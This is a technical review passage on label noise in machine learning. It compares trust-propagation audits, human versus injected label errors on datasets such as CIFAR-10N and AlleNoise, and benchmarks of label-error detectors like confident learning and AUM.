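Ouattara and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at four rates of label flipping. They measured how much trust reached the output when the input was fully trusted. The table also includes two simpler measures, the model's average confidence and the share of training labels that contradict its confident predictions.

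| Flip rate | Test accuracy | Trust | Trust when told the rate | Average confidence | Contradicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 0.682 | 0.951 | 0.841 | 9.9% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.684 | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 0.681 | 0.805 | 0.476 | 46.1% |

Trust falls by almost a third between the first two rows and then stays flat, even though accuracy drops by another 12 points. Ouattara and colleagues call this a tripwire, meaning that trust detects corruption but doesn't measure how much there is. They explain that at a 10% flip rate, practically every batch of 128 examples already contains a wrong label. Only about one batch in 700,000 would be clean by chance.

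The same arithmetic could be tested at lower noise rates. If one label in a thousand were wrong, about 88% of batches would still contain no wrong labels, and trust should fall much less. The audit didn't test rates between 0 and 10%, where most of the natural noise in popular benchmarks lies, so it can't show whether a fall in trust would reveal label noise in an ordinary dataset.

More seriously, the drop may come partly from the label opinion. The noisy runs used vacuous opinions, as if nothing were known about the labels. It is unclear what opinion the clean run used, but it may have been full trust, since its score of 0.998 is the same in both trust columns and the version given the noise rate would have treated clean labels as fully trusted. In a separate MNIST test with fully trusted data, a similar network scored 0.989. Networks with vacuous opinions about both features and labels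 scored only 0.31 to 0.34, though on noisy data.

If the clean run had trusted labels and the others didn't, the score would have fallen somewhat even with no wrong labels. The missing control is a run trained on clean labels with a vacuous opinion. A score near 0.998 would mean that PaTAS had detected the flips, and a score near 0.68 would mean that it had only reflected the opinion it received.

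That concern definitely applies to the version that is given the flip rate. At a flip rate p, its label opinion is (1 − p, 0, p), which has a probability of 1 − p/2. This gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three noisy rows, close to the reported trust scores of 0.951, 0.872 and 0.805. The steady decline shows that the calculation responds sensibly to its input, but it is weak evidence of detection because the flip rate was supplied. A program that printed 1 − p would fall just as steadily without examining the model. Giving PaTAS the wrong rate would be more informative. If it scored about 0.87 on clean data when given a flip rate of 30%, that would show that the score comes from the opinion.

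The simpler measures did well without any prior information about the labels. The share of contradicted labels matched the flip rate almost exactly up to 30%, and average confidence fell steadily as more labels were flipped. Ouattara and colleagues point out that the first measure needs the training data at the time of the audit and the second needs clean held-out data, whereas PaTAS needs neither once it has its trust values. But PaTAS has to compute those values from the gradients, either during training or by replaying it, so someone with only the finished model couldn't run this audit. In their implementation, training ran at about 7 steps a second with PaTAS and 2,200 without it.

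### Tests beyond random flips

Another PaTAS experiment separates trust from accuracy better than the audit does. Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of the MNIST training images by adding a small patch and swapping the labels of sixes and nines. On clean test images, the network classified 98% of threes and 97.6% of sixes correctly. But over ten training runs, trust averaged 0.884 for threes and 0.503 for sixes, so the trust score was not just tracking accuracy.

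But the researchers had set PaTAS to distrust the patched pixels and the swapped labels. The gap remained when they later replaced the opinions about the input images with estimates from the data, but the parameters had apparently already acquired their low trust from labels marked as bad. A test on breast cancer data had the same limitation, because PaTAS was set to distrust all the labels. After the researchers replaced every label in this two-class dataset, the network was right on only 3% to 4% of clean test cases, and trust fell to zero.

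The method also worked on colour photographs in CIFAR-10, where a network trained with artificial label noise had a trust score of 0.521, compared with 0.697 for one trained on clean labels. None of the PaTAS experiments used naturally occurring label errors, although CIFAR-10N has such errors for the same photographs.

Cheng and colleagues had already found in 2020 that trust can stop falling as more labels are damaged. They altered between 10% and 100% of MNIST labels and gave each damaged example a vacuous opinion, so DeepTrust's input identified exactly which examples were bad. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trust fell from 78.5% to 60.7% with 10% of labels altered and to 50.0% with 20%. It stayed at that level as more labels were altered, while accuracy fell from 72% to 36%. When they split the same neurons into two layers, accuracy was about the same but trust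 levelled off at 25%. A trust score of 50% or 25% therefore means little without the score of a network of the same shape trained on clean labels.

Cheng and colleagues applied DeepTrust to one natural failure. They trained a network on more than 7,000 state polls from the 2016 American presidential election, and it wrongly predicted that Hillary Clinton would win. DeepTrust gave that prediction a trust score of only 0.21. But they had used the actual election results to calculate how far to trust the network, so the low score could not have served as a warning before the vote.

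## Training on human errors compared with random flips

Nearly all the noise-trained models described so far learned from labels that a program had changed. They can stand in for models trained on ordinary flawed data only if human errors affect a model in much the same way as random flips at the same rate. Testing this requires human errors, the correct label for every example, and a matching set of artificial errors. Several teams have built such datasets, and their results disagree about which kind of error does more harm.

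### Collecting errors at a known rate

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid 747 workers on Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, for three cents per ten images and with a two-minute limit. They did not check the answers against the original labels, and rejected only workers who answered in a fixed pattern. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has noise rates of 9.0% by majority vote, 17% to 18% for single answers, and 40.2% for the "worst" set, which uses a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one. Human workers made the errors in the "worst" set, but this selection rule makes them more common than they would be in practice.

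CIFAR-100N does the same for a dataset with 100 classes, using one worker per image, and has a noise rate of 40.2%. Some of its errors are debatable. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man".

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, created label noise by replacing images instead of changing labels. They ran Google image searches for the classes in two collections, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday things) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Annotators checked 212,588 results and found about 67,000 that did not match their label. Jiang and colleagues substituted these for correct training images at ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. The errors are natural, but they come from a search engine matching the text around a picture, not from annotators.

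The most realistic text collection is *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024), which has 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. Sellers had listed 74,094 of the products in the wrong category, including a mobile phone under phone batteries, and customers or Allegro's staff supplied the right one. Although the errors are real, the researchers set the noise rate at about 15% by choosing how many correctly listed products to add.

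In *NoisywikiHow*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) also call their program-generated noise "real-world". Their 89,143 examples are steps from how-to articles, which a model has to match to one of 158 goals. For instance, "Check calories on food packaging" belongs to "Losing Weight". To add an error, the program replaces a step with a very similar one from another category and keeps the old label. It starts with the steps that have the closest matches in other categories, on the assumption that people find those hardest to label. The noise rate goes up to 60%. Rączkowska and colleagues correctly classify this noise as synthetic, so *NoisywikiHow* provides no direct evidence about human errors.

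### How far human errors depend on the image

Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors in CIFAR-10N depend on the image as well as its class. For comparison, they generated artificial labels from the workers' transition matrix, so the rate at which any one class is mislabeled as another is the same in both sets.

1. Sort the images of each true class into five clusters that a network trained on clean labels finds similar.
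2. For each cluster, calculate the share of images with each label. This gives a list p of ten shares.
3. Measure the squared distance between the human and artificial lists, |p(human) − p(artificial)|².
4. Alter the images slightly, cluster them again, and measure the distance between two artificial lists. This shows how much distance chance alone produces.

If human errors depended only on the class, both kinds of distance would follow the same distribution. A t-test over ten repetitions gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, which exaggerates the certainty because the repetitions reuse the same images and labels. The conclusion that human errors depend on more than the class is still sound, because the mix of wrong labels for deer, for example, visibly changes from one cluster to another.

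The test doesn't measure how much the image matters, but the published noise rates allow a rough estimate. If the image alone determined whether workers made a mistake, all three would fail on the same images, and about 18% of images would have at least one wrong answer. If the image made no difference, the share would be

1 − 0.828 × 0.819 × 0.824 = 44%.

The actual share is 40.2%, much closer to the second figure. Most errors in CIFAR-10N therefore look like individual slips, and a minority come from images that many people mislabel.

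### Accuracy at the same noise rate

The table compares models trained without any method for handling noise. The accuracies for artificial errors on CIFAR are calculated from the gaps that Wei and colleagues published. The web figures are averages over all ten noise levels for networks trained from scratch, each measured at its best point during training.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Artificial errors | Accuracy with natural errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
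|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | Workers' transition matrix | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | Workers' transition matrix | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | Workers' transition matrix | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| AlleNoise | 15% | Symmetric | 63.7% | 72.0% |
| Web errors, Mini-ImageNet | 0–80% | Symmetric | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| Web errors, Stanford Cars | 0–80% | Symmetric | 77.7% | 53.8% |

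With clean labels, the CIFAR-10 network reaches 92.9% accuracy. At a 9% noise rate, human errors lower that by about five points and artificial errors by less than one. Sellers' errors also did far more damage than random flips, but web errors did less. The web result depends partly on whether the network is pretrained. When Jiang and colleagues started with a network trained on a large clean collection, web errors were no longer less harmful than random flips on Mini-ImageNet (81.6% accuracy with web errors and 82.3% with random flips), but they remained much less harmful on Stanford Cars.

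Wu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as the web study. They trained a language model for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and its accuracy on clean examples fell much less with lookalike substitutions than with symmetric flips at rates of 40% and 60%. They concluded that models generalise better under real-world noise.

In *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (November 2026), Peng, Zeng and colleagues found that training with human errors gave lower accuracy than training with artificial ones on one dataset and higher accuracy on another. They studied federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data, and simulated 20 sites with about 40% wrong labels. With the standard method, which averages the sites' models after each round of training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.1% with human errors and 72.8% with artificial ones. On CIFAR-100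 it was 50.9% with human errors and 40.7% with artificial ones.

The models with human labels trained for 300 rounds, while those with artificial errors trained for 200 on CIFAR-10 and 250 on CIFAR-100. The longer training could explain the small gap on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with artificial errors had peaked at 80.3% before falling to 72.8%. It is unlikely to explain the gap on CIFAR-100, because the extra rounds would tend to hurt the model with human labels, which did better.

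The choice of artificial errors probably matters more. Wei and colleagues copied the workers' transition matrix for CIFAR-100 and found a gap of about one point. Peng and colleagues gave each site its own random set of flips and found a gap of ten points in the opposite direction. A claim that human errors are more or less harmful than random flips therefore means little unless it describes the flips.

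### Why the results disagree

The datasets differ in what a wrong label teaches the model. In CIFAR-10N and AlleNoise, every mislabelled example belongs to another class that is also in the test. For example, a deer labelled "horse" teaches the model something false about deer, which it will be tested on. In the web datasets and NoisywikiHow, the mislabelled examples come from elsewhere and resemble correct examples of the label they are given, and some belong to none of the categories. In NoisywikiHow, the step "Mow your lawn and the leaves" comes from an article on cleaning up a garden but is labelled "Lawn Care". If the test has no category for garden clean-up, a model can learn this association without losing accuracy.

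Out-of-category errors may therefore seem mild only because the test contains no images from outside the category list. Neither study isolated this effect, but researchers could do so with Jiang and colleagues' collection by comparing mislabeled images from inside and outside the list at the same noise rate.

Jiang and colleagues instead propose that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. The AlleNoise experiments test the effect of similarity more directly. When labels were artificially moved only between neighbouring categories, such as summer and winter tyres, accuracy was 71.8%, almost the same as with symmetric flips. When labels were moved to the categories that a trained classifier was most likely to confuse with the correct ones, accuracy was 70.8%. Similarity between classes thus accounts for little of the eight-point gap between sellers' errors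 and symmetric flips, and it didn't make the errors less harmful.

The uneven spread of sellers' errors is a better explanation for that gap. More than half the products (56%) are in categories where fewer than 5% of labels are wrong, while 11% are in categories where more than 40% are wrong. Sellers often list all-season tyres under summer tyres, and safety shoes under derby shoes or ankle boots. In the worst categories, wrong labels can outnumber right ones, so a model that learns the most common label learns the error, even though the overall noise rate is 15%. Errors in the artificial versions were not concentrated in this way. Generating flips from the sellers' transition matrix, as Wei and colleagues did with the CIFAR workers, would show how much of the gap is due to this concentration.

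The comparison also depends on the noise rate. At 15%, symmetric flips lowered the AlleNoise classifier's accuracy by less than three points, so almost any consistent error looks more harmful by comparison. At 40%, accuracy was 67.3% with symmetric flips but between 52.9% and 55.2% with three kinds of class-dependent flips. The results in which realistic noise does less harm than random flips come from high noise rates, where random flips do the most damage, or from averages that include those rates.

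Long training also makes random flips look more harmful relative to web errors. Networks tend to learn what most of the labels support before they memorise random flips, so accuracy rises and then falls. Jiang and colleagues found that it fell a lot with random flips, much less with web errors, and hardly at all with web errors on Stanford Cars. Training length can't explain the whole difference, since networks trained from scratch on web errors also had higher peak accuracy than those trained on random flips.

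Human errors can do less harm than artificial ones, depending on the training method. Wei and colleagues also tried ELR, which discourages a network from abandoning the predictions it made early in training. ELR scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with human errors than with artificial ones on every version of CIFAR-10N.

### Errors a model memorises and errors it learns

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, examined how networks come to reproduce a wrong label. They used an existing definition of memorisation that compares models trained with and without the example:

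memorisation = P(model gives the label | example in the training set) − P(model gives the label | example left out)

A high value means the model gives the label only because it saw that example. The value is low if the model never learns the label, or if it would have made the same mistake anyway because it learned the pattern from other examples.

Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on one set of CIFAR-10N labels, leaving out a different random selection of examples each time. They used these networks to estimate how likely a network was to predict an image's given label when it had trained on that image and when it had not. They repeated this with artificial labels from the same transition matrix. Many artificial errors had low probabilities in both cases, meaning that the networks failed to learn them even when trained on them. Human errors more often had high probabilities in both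 cases, so networks gave these wrong labels even to images they had not trained on.

In a similar measurement, Peng and colleagues split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and counted how many of the wrong labels each model predicted.

| Labels | Predicted by the model trained on them | Predicted by the other model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial | 36.3% | 4.9% | 31 points |
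| CIFAR-10N, human | 64.2% | 13.0% | 51 points |
| CIFAR-100, artificial | 59.2% | 0.6% | 59 points |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 68.1% | 12.4% | 56 points |

Peng and colleagues measure memorisation by the first column, which is higher for human errors on both datasets. The last column is closer to Lim and colleagues' definition, and it is much higher for human errors on CIFAR-10 but slightly lower on CIFAR-100. The clearest difference on CIFAR-100 is in the second column, where the model could not have memorised the labels because it was not trained on them.

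Some of this difference comes from the consistency of human errors, which an experimenter can imitate. The artificial flips varied from site to site, so they partly cancelled out in the shared model. When Peng and colleagues made all the sites use a common ranking of wrong classes, the model that had not seen the CIFAR-10 labels predicted 11.2% of the wrong ones, up from 4.7% in the same training run. That is close to the 13.0% for human errors. On CIFAR-100 the share rose only from 0.6% to 0.7%, probably because most sites still spread their flips over many classes.

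The AlleNoise classifier shows the strongest effect. By the end of training, it repeated the seller's mistake on up to 70% of the mislabelled products in the validation set. The share was close to zero with symmetric flips and 2% to 8% with flips between related categories. The model had never seen the validation products, so it had learned the sellers' habits rather than memorised individual products, although Rączkowska and colleagues call this memorisation too.

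Those habits could account for most of the lost accuracy. Sellers had mislabelled about 15% of the test products, and the researchers scored predictions against the correct categories. Repeating 70% of the sellers' mistakes would therefore make about 10.5% of all predictions wrong. Accuracy was 11.1 points lower than with clean training, although a model trained on clean labels would also get some of these products wrong.

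The kind of noise matters when testing a detector of bad reasoning on noise-trained models. Symmetric flips add no false rule for the detector to find, but a model trained on the sellers' errors applies one to new products, and its explanations may look sensible. If it files an all-season tyre under summer tyres because of the word "tyre", a check like TOWER's would probably accept the reason, since the word is closely related to the category.

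### Generating more realistic errors

Lim and colleagues used their findings to design more realistic artificial noise. They looked at the wrong human labels that networks had learned without memorising, and mapped the images with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Many of these errors formed tight groups within the correct class, and the wrong label was often the nearest other class. One group contained deer that workers had labelled as horses. Some of these animals look like moose, which have no class in CIFAR-10.

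Cluster-based noise imitates these groups. The program picks several random points within each class on a flattened version of the CLIP map. It then relabels every image of that class within a set radius of any of these points as the nearest other class. The experimenter adjusts the radius and the number of points to reach the intended noise rate.

Lim and colleagues compared cluster-based noise with boundary noise, an established method that mostly flips the labels of examples a network finds hard to tell apart. At a 35% noise rate, ordinary training reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with cluster-based noise and 84.4% with boundary noise. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 46.2% and 63.4%. Cluster-based noise is clearly harder to learn from, but this doesn't show that its errors are more like human ones.

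Lim and colleagues did not compare accuracy under cluster-based noise with accuracy under human errors. Results from Wei and colleagues allow a rough comparison, though the training set-ups may differ. With about 40% human errors, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.5% on CIFAR-100. Cluster-based noise reduced accuracy more at a lower noise rate, especially on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was nine points lower. Cluster-based noise therefore appears to be too harmful to match human errors, while boundary noise may be too mild.

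Human errors also have a different structure from cluster-based noise, which mislabels every image inside a chosen area and none outside it. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers chose the same wrong label for only about 0.5% of images. This is the difference between the published rates for images with at least one wrong label (40.2%) and images on which the workers disagreed (39.7%). A closer imitation would combine many scattered errors with a few small clusters in which only some labels are wrong. It would also put the clusters where images mislead people, whereas Lim and colleagues place them at random.

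CIFAR-10N lets an experimenter use real human errors instead of imitating them. Mixing the original labels with the "worst" set gives any noise rate from 0% to 40.2%, which would be enough for the lower half of a ladder like the one used to tune TOWER. Few other datasets allow this, because paying several people to label every example is expensive. Lim and colleagues note that the existing ones mostly show animals and vehicles.

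## Label-error detectors on injected and human mistakes

Injected flips give a nearly exact record of which labels are wrong, so they can be used to test detectors that look for label errors. It is an open question whether a detector that finds random flips also finds human mistakes.

### Three ways to score a label

Three widely used methods train a classifier on the suspect data and look for labels that conflict with its output. The simplest ranks examples by their loss. For an example x with the label y, the loss is

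L = −log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. If a photograph is labelled "cat" and the classifier gives "cat" 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 20% it is 1.61. A person then rechecks the examples in order, starting with the highest loss. A classifier may have memorised wrong labels it trained on, so researchers often split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others.

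Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), also estimates how many labels are wrong.

1. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples with that label. The average is the class's threshold.
2. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable class, and if it reaches none, leave the example out of the count.
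3. Count the examples with label i and assigned class j in a table C(i, j). Examples off the diagonal look mislabelled.
4. Scale each row up to the full number of examples with that label. Then flag the estimated number of errors, for instance by taking the examples with the lowest probability for their own label.

Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "cat". For 800 of them, the model's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, and for 40 of those 800 the class is "dog". The estimate is then 40/800 × 1,000 = 50 dogs labelled as cats. Separate thresholds help when a model is less confident about some classes than others, because a modest probability is normal for those classes and not a sign of error. The theory behind the estimate assumes class-dependent noise, but the human errors in CIFAR-10N violate this assumption.

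The area under the margin, or AUM, uses the whole course of training. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) introduced it for neural networks, which produce a raw score z, called a logit, for every class before converting the scores to probabilities. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other class, and AUM averages it over the E passes through the data:

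AUM = (1/E) Σ (z of the given label − highest other z)

Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so a dog labelled "cat" will usually start with a higher logit for "dog" than for "cat", which makes its margin negative. Even if the margin turns positive later, the average still includes the negative values from the early passes.

### Planted errors as a threshold

AUM ranks the examples, but a user still has to choose a cutoff. The 2020 paper does this by adding deliberate label errors. It relabels a random subset of the training examples as a made-up class. With N examples and c real classes, the subset has N/(c + 1) members, so the made-up class is about as large as the others. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 4,545 images.

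The planted examples have nothing in common except their label, so the network can learn that label only by memorising them one at a time. Their AUM values therefore show what values to expect from mislabelled examples with this dataset and network. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of those values, and the method flags every other example at or below it. A second run plants a different subset and checks the examples that were planted in the first.

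According to the paper, the planted examples are "guaranteed" to mimic mislabelled data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, the cut-off separated right labels from wrong ones. But George and colleagues point out that the method assumes the planted noise has similar properties to the noise already in the data. That assumption is reasonable for random flips, which the network also has to memorise one by one, but doubtful for mistakes it learns as a pattern, such as the deer labelled as horses. Such an error could have a higher AUM than almost all the planted ones, and the cut-off would then miss it. Comparing planted examples with the human errors in CIFAR-10N would show how many errors are missed this way.

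### How often people confirm a flag

Researchers can also test detectors on errors that nobody planted. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten popular datasets and showed the flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk. Five workers judged each example, which counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with the given label. The workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags across the datasets, ranging from 15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 90% for the sound clips of AudioSet.

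Some false alarms were correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a view from an aircraft's cockpit labelled "airplane". The study's estimate of 3.3% wrong labels is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged examples. In two very large datasets, they saw only a sample of those.

The 51% is probably too high, because the rule counts disagreement among workers as confirmation that the label is wrong. If five workers chose at random among four answers, the rule would confirm an error about 90% of the time, because fewer than three would pick the given label. Of the 1,310 flagged IMDb reviews, 725 counted as errors, but in 552 of those the workers had not agreed on any answer.

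Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, had the IMDb and Amazon reviews judged again by workers who had to pass a qualification test and further hidden checks. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for IMDb and from 0.01 to 0.56 for Amazon. The share of the detector's flags that workers confirmed fell from 55% to 41% for IMDb and from 73% to 51% for Amazon. Human answer keys can also be noisy, and here the noise in the earlier judgments made the detector look more accurate than it was.

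### Noise made from annotators' disagreements

Chong and colleagues wanted errors that people had really made but whose number an experimenter could control. Many datasets keep several annotators' answers for each example, or have crowd labels as well as expert ones. The answers that lost out are a supply of human mistakes, and there are three ways of putting them back:

- The dissenting-label method picks examples at random and replaces the final label with one that an annotator gave instead. It imitates imperfect quality control.
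- The dissenting-worker method picks an annotator at random, restores all of that person's dissenting labels, and moves on to another until it reaches the noise rate. It imitates gaps in training, since one person's mistakes tend to follow a pattern.
- The crowd-majority method uses the label that most of the crowd chose wherever it differs from the final one. These are the hardest errors, because several people made the same mistake.

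The main test used TweetNLP, a set of 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts, and later crowd workers, labeled each word's part of speech. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (Chong et al., 2022) uses the word "advice" to illustrate how the crowd workers' mistakes differ from random flips. A random flip might label it an adjective, but crowd workers confused it with "advise" and labeled it a verb.

DeBERTa, a language model, was trained on versions of the data with up to 20% noise. Its accuracy on clean test data stayed high with random or class-dependent flips but fell with human errors, and the fall was roughly linear with crowd-majority errors.

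### Better on paper, worse in fact

An organisation with flawed training labels usually has flawed test labels too, so Chong and colleagues also measured accuracy on test data with the same kind of noise. Measured accuracy was 89.3% on two versions of TweetNLP, but true accuracy differed. It was 92.8% on the version with 5% dissenting labels, mostly from dissenting workers, and 82.0% on the crowd-majority version, where 20.5% of labels were wrong.

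Scattered label errors lower a good model's measured accuracy, because its correct answers to mislabelled questions are marked wrong. When errors follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern and is marked right for repeating it. A model that reproduced the crowd's labels perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 79.5%. The real model's true accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. As Chong and colleagues added more patterned errors, measured accuracy rose while true accuracy fell.

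Chong and colleagues ranked the test labels by loss and corrected as many of the highest-loss labels as there were errors. Measured accuracy moved to 92.9% with 5% noise, almost exactly the true figure, but only to 88.5% with crowd-majority noise, still more than six points too high. A mistake that the model has learned has a low loss, so it ranks near the bottom.

### How closely the noise resembles real mistakes

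Chong and colleagues describe human errors as harder to detect than random flips, but they didn't report a detection score for random flips, so the drop in detection wasn't measured. Their evidence is the Wasserstein distance between the losses of wrong labels and those of right ones, which they calculated for each kind of noise. This distance is the average amount by which one set of losses would have to shift to match the other. A small distance means that wrong labels are hard to tell apart from right ones.

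| Kind of error | TweetNLP | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-dependent flips | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Errors verified by hand | – | 2.67 |

The hand-verified errors are much closer to the right labels than either kind of artificial flip in the same dataset. That comparison is solid, but it probably understates the difference because people checked only reviews that a detector had already flagged, so real errors with low losses were less likely to be included.

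The evidence that re-used disagreements match real errors is weaker, because no column contains both types of noise. The crowd-majority figure of 2.33 is close to 2.67, but one comes from tagging words and the other from judging film reviews. A dataset with several annotators per example and a full expert check of its final labels would allow a direct comparison.

The detection scores show that some human errors are much harder to find than others. Chong and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. A random ranking's score is about equal to the fraction of labels that are wrong. The average of three DeBERTa models scored 0.68 on the 5% version of TweetNLP, where chance is 0.05, and 0.48 on the crowd-majority version, where chance is 0.20.

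Confident learning scored 0.30 and 0.41 on the same two versions, but with a much weaker classifier. When Chong and colleagues applied it to the three DeBERTa models, it scored 0.68 and 0.48, the same as plain loss, so most of the improvement came from the classifier. The DeBERTa ranking also did better on IMDb's natural errors. Workers confirmed 69% of its 1,310 most suspicious reviews as errors, compared with 41% of the original confident-learning flags.

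### Whether a winner on flips wins on real errors

A benchmark on injected noise could help someone choose a detector even if every method does worse on human errors, as long as it ranks the methods in the same order as human errors would. Four benchmarks offer evidence on whether injected noise does this, some more directly than others.

In AQuA, Goswami and colleagues compared AUM, confident learning, SimiFeat (which checks each label against those of similar examples) and CINCER (which asks an expert about suspicious examples). SimiFeat was best at finding injected errors, CINCER was close behind, and confident learning was last. The benchmark includes code for the three noising methods of Chong and colleagues, but the published detection scores cover only artificial noise, so they leave open how the detectors compare on human mistakes.

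AQuA tests detectors on natural errors only indirectly, by having each detector clean data with no added noise and then measuring how well a classifier trained on that data performs. Confident learning was again the weakest, lowering the classifier's F1 score on 15 of 16 datasets. The other three detectors showed no consistent order. Classifier performance is a poor test of detection, because a detector that removes many good examples can harm the classifier even if it finds every error.

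The AQuA ranking on injected noise also gives little evidence about which detector to use on real data, because a program that flags nothing would come close to winning. The score is an average of the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for right labels, weighted by the number of each. At noise rate r, a program that flags nothing would score 2(1 − r)²/(2 − r), which is 97.0, 85.3 and 45.0 at the three rates used (2%, 10% and 40%), for an average of 75.8. Under what Goswami and colleagues call asymmetric noise, AUM scored between 75.6 and 75.8 on 13 of the 16 datasets, so it apparently flagged almost nothing. SimiFeat averaged 76.9, and confident learning fell below 75.8 on all but one dataset.

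### A ranking that turned upside down

Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, ran the same detectors on both injected and human label errors. Their own detector, SEMD, applies confident learning to a simple classifier on top of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. They compared it with SimiFeat, confident learning on a fully trained network, and TracIn, which ranks examples by self-influence. A fifth method, which wasn't trained on any of the labels, used CLIP to pick the class name that best fitted each picture and flagged the label if it was different.

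The table shows F1 scores for one kind of injected noise, which changes 30% of each class's labels to one other class, and for the answers of single human annotators.

| Method | CIFAR-10, injected | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, injected | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMD | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Confident learning | 0.964 | 0.881 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| SimiFeat | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.770 |
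| TracIn | 0.958 | 0.914 | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| CLIP without training | 0.876 | 0.770 | 0.686 | 0.779 |

On CIFAR-100, the ranking of the methods with human errors is the exact reverse of their ranking with injected ones. The gaps between methods are small with human errors, so the order may not be stable, but SEMD certainly no longer has a large lead. SEMD was among the top two in all six tests with injected noise, but with human errors it came fourth of five on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100.

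The noise rate doesn't explain this. Srikanth and colleagues also injected what they considered the most human-like noise, giving each image the wrong label that a trained model found most plausible. SEMD was the best method at rates of 20%, 30% and 40% on both datasets, and the human error rates were 17% and 40%. So even image-dependent flips at a similar rate failed to identify the best method for human mistakes. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that SEMD's predictions resemble the annotators' answers more than the other methods' predictions do, which would make SEMD miss more human mistakes, because a detector can't flag a mistake that its own classifier makes.

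TracIn did better, placing first and second on the human errors and scoring best in three of the six injected tests. But it used a cut-off from confident learning, and its results were sensitive to that choice.

### Labelling rules and web labels

George and colleagues tested detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets. They produced the realistic noise with labelling rules, which are simple programs that label examples automatically and fail in predictable places. These rules were wrong between 3% and 50% of the time. They produced the artificial noise by giving each example a 30% chance of receiving a random label. The random label could be the correct one, so only about 15% of labels changed in the 15 datasets with two classes.

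They judged a detector by how well a classifier performed after training on the examples the detector did not flag. Across all combinations of detector and dataset, they found no clear correlation between results on the two kinds of noise. That is evidence against choosing a detector by its score on random flips, although the difference in noise rates could explain some of the scatter. The result also may not apply to human errors, because rules written by experts produce different mistakes from tired annotators.

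George and colleagues found that when they chose the filtering threshold by performance on held-out data with the same errors, the best choice was usually to remove nothing. A classifier scored better on that data if it repeated the errors in its training data, much as happened with the crowd's mistakes in TweetNLP. When the held-out labels were clean, filtering mostly helped.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) has the most favourable results for injected noise. It compares 25 detectors, including loss, AUM and several versions of confident learning. Each could flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, so none depended on its own cut-off. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that each method missed in CIFAR-10. The version of confident learning in the table scores each example with a model that didn't train on it and flags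 the least probable labels in each class.

| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Human, 9% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the last pass | 9.0 | 8.5 | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| Loss averaged over training | 7.5 | 6.0 | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| AUM | 7.1 | 5.6 | 23.9 | 13.1 |
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 7.2 | 5.7 | 23.4 | 12.6 |
| Confident learning | 9.3 | 9.3 | 37.4 | 16.5 |

Every method missed more human errors than random flips. The figures for 9% human noise are high partly because rare errors are harder to pick out. That doesn't explain the gap at 40% human noise, because 40% lies between the two symmetric noise rates. At that level, the two margin methods missed about twice as many human errors as random flips.

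With 50% symmetric noise, the best three of the 25 methods were AUM, the margin of averaged probabilities, and a count of how often the prediction disagreed with the label during training. The same three were best with 40% human errors, though in a different order. On two collections labelled from the web, AUM came second for clothing photographs and sixth for pictures of food. This suggests that AUM's trouble in AQuA came from its cut-off or set-up, not from the ranking it produces.

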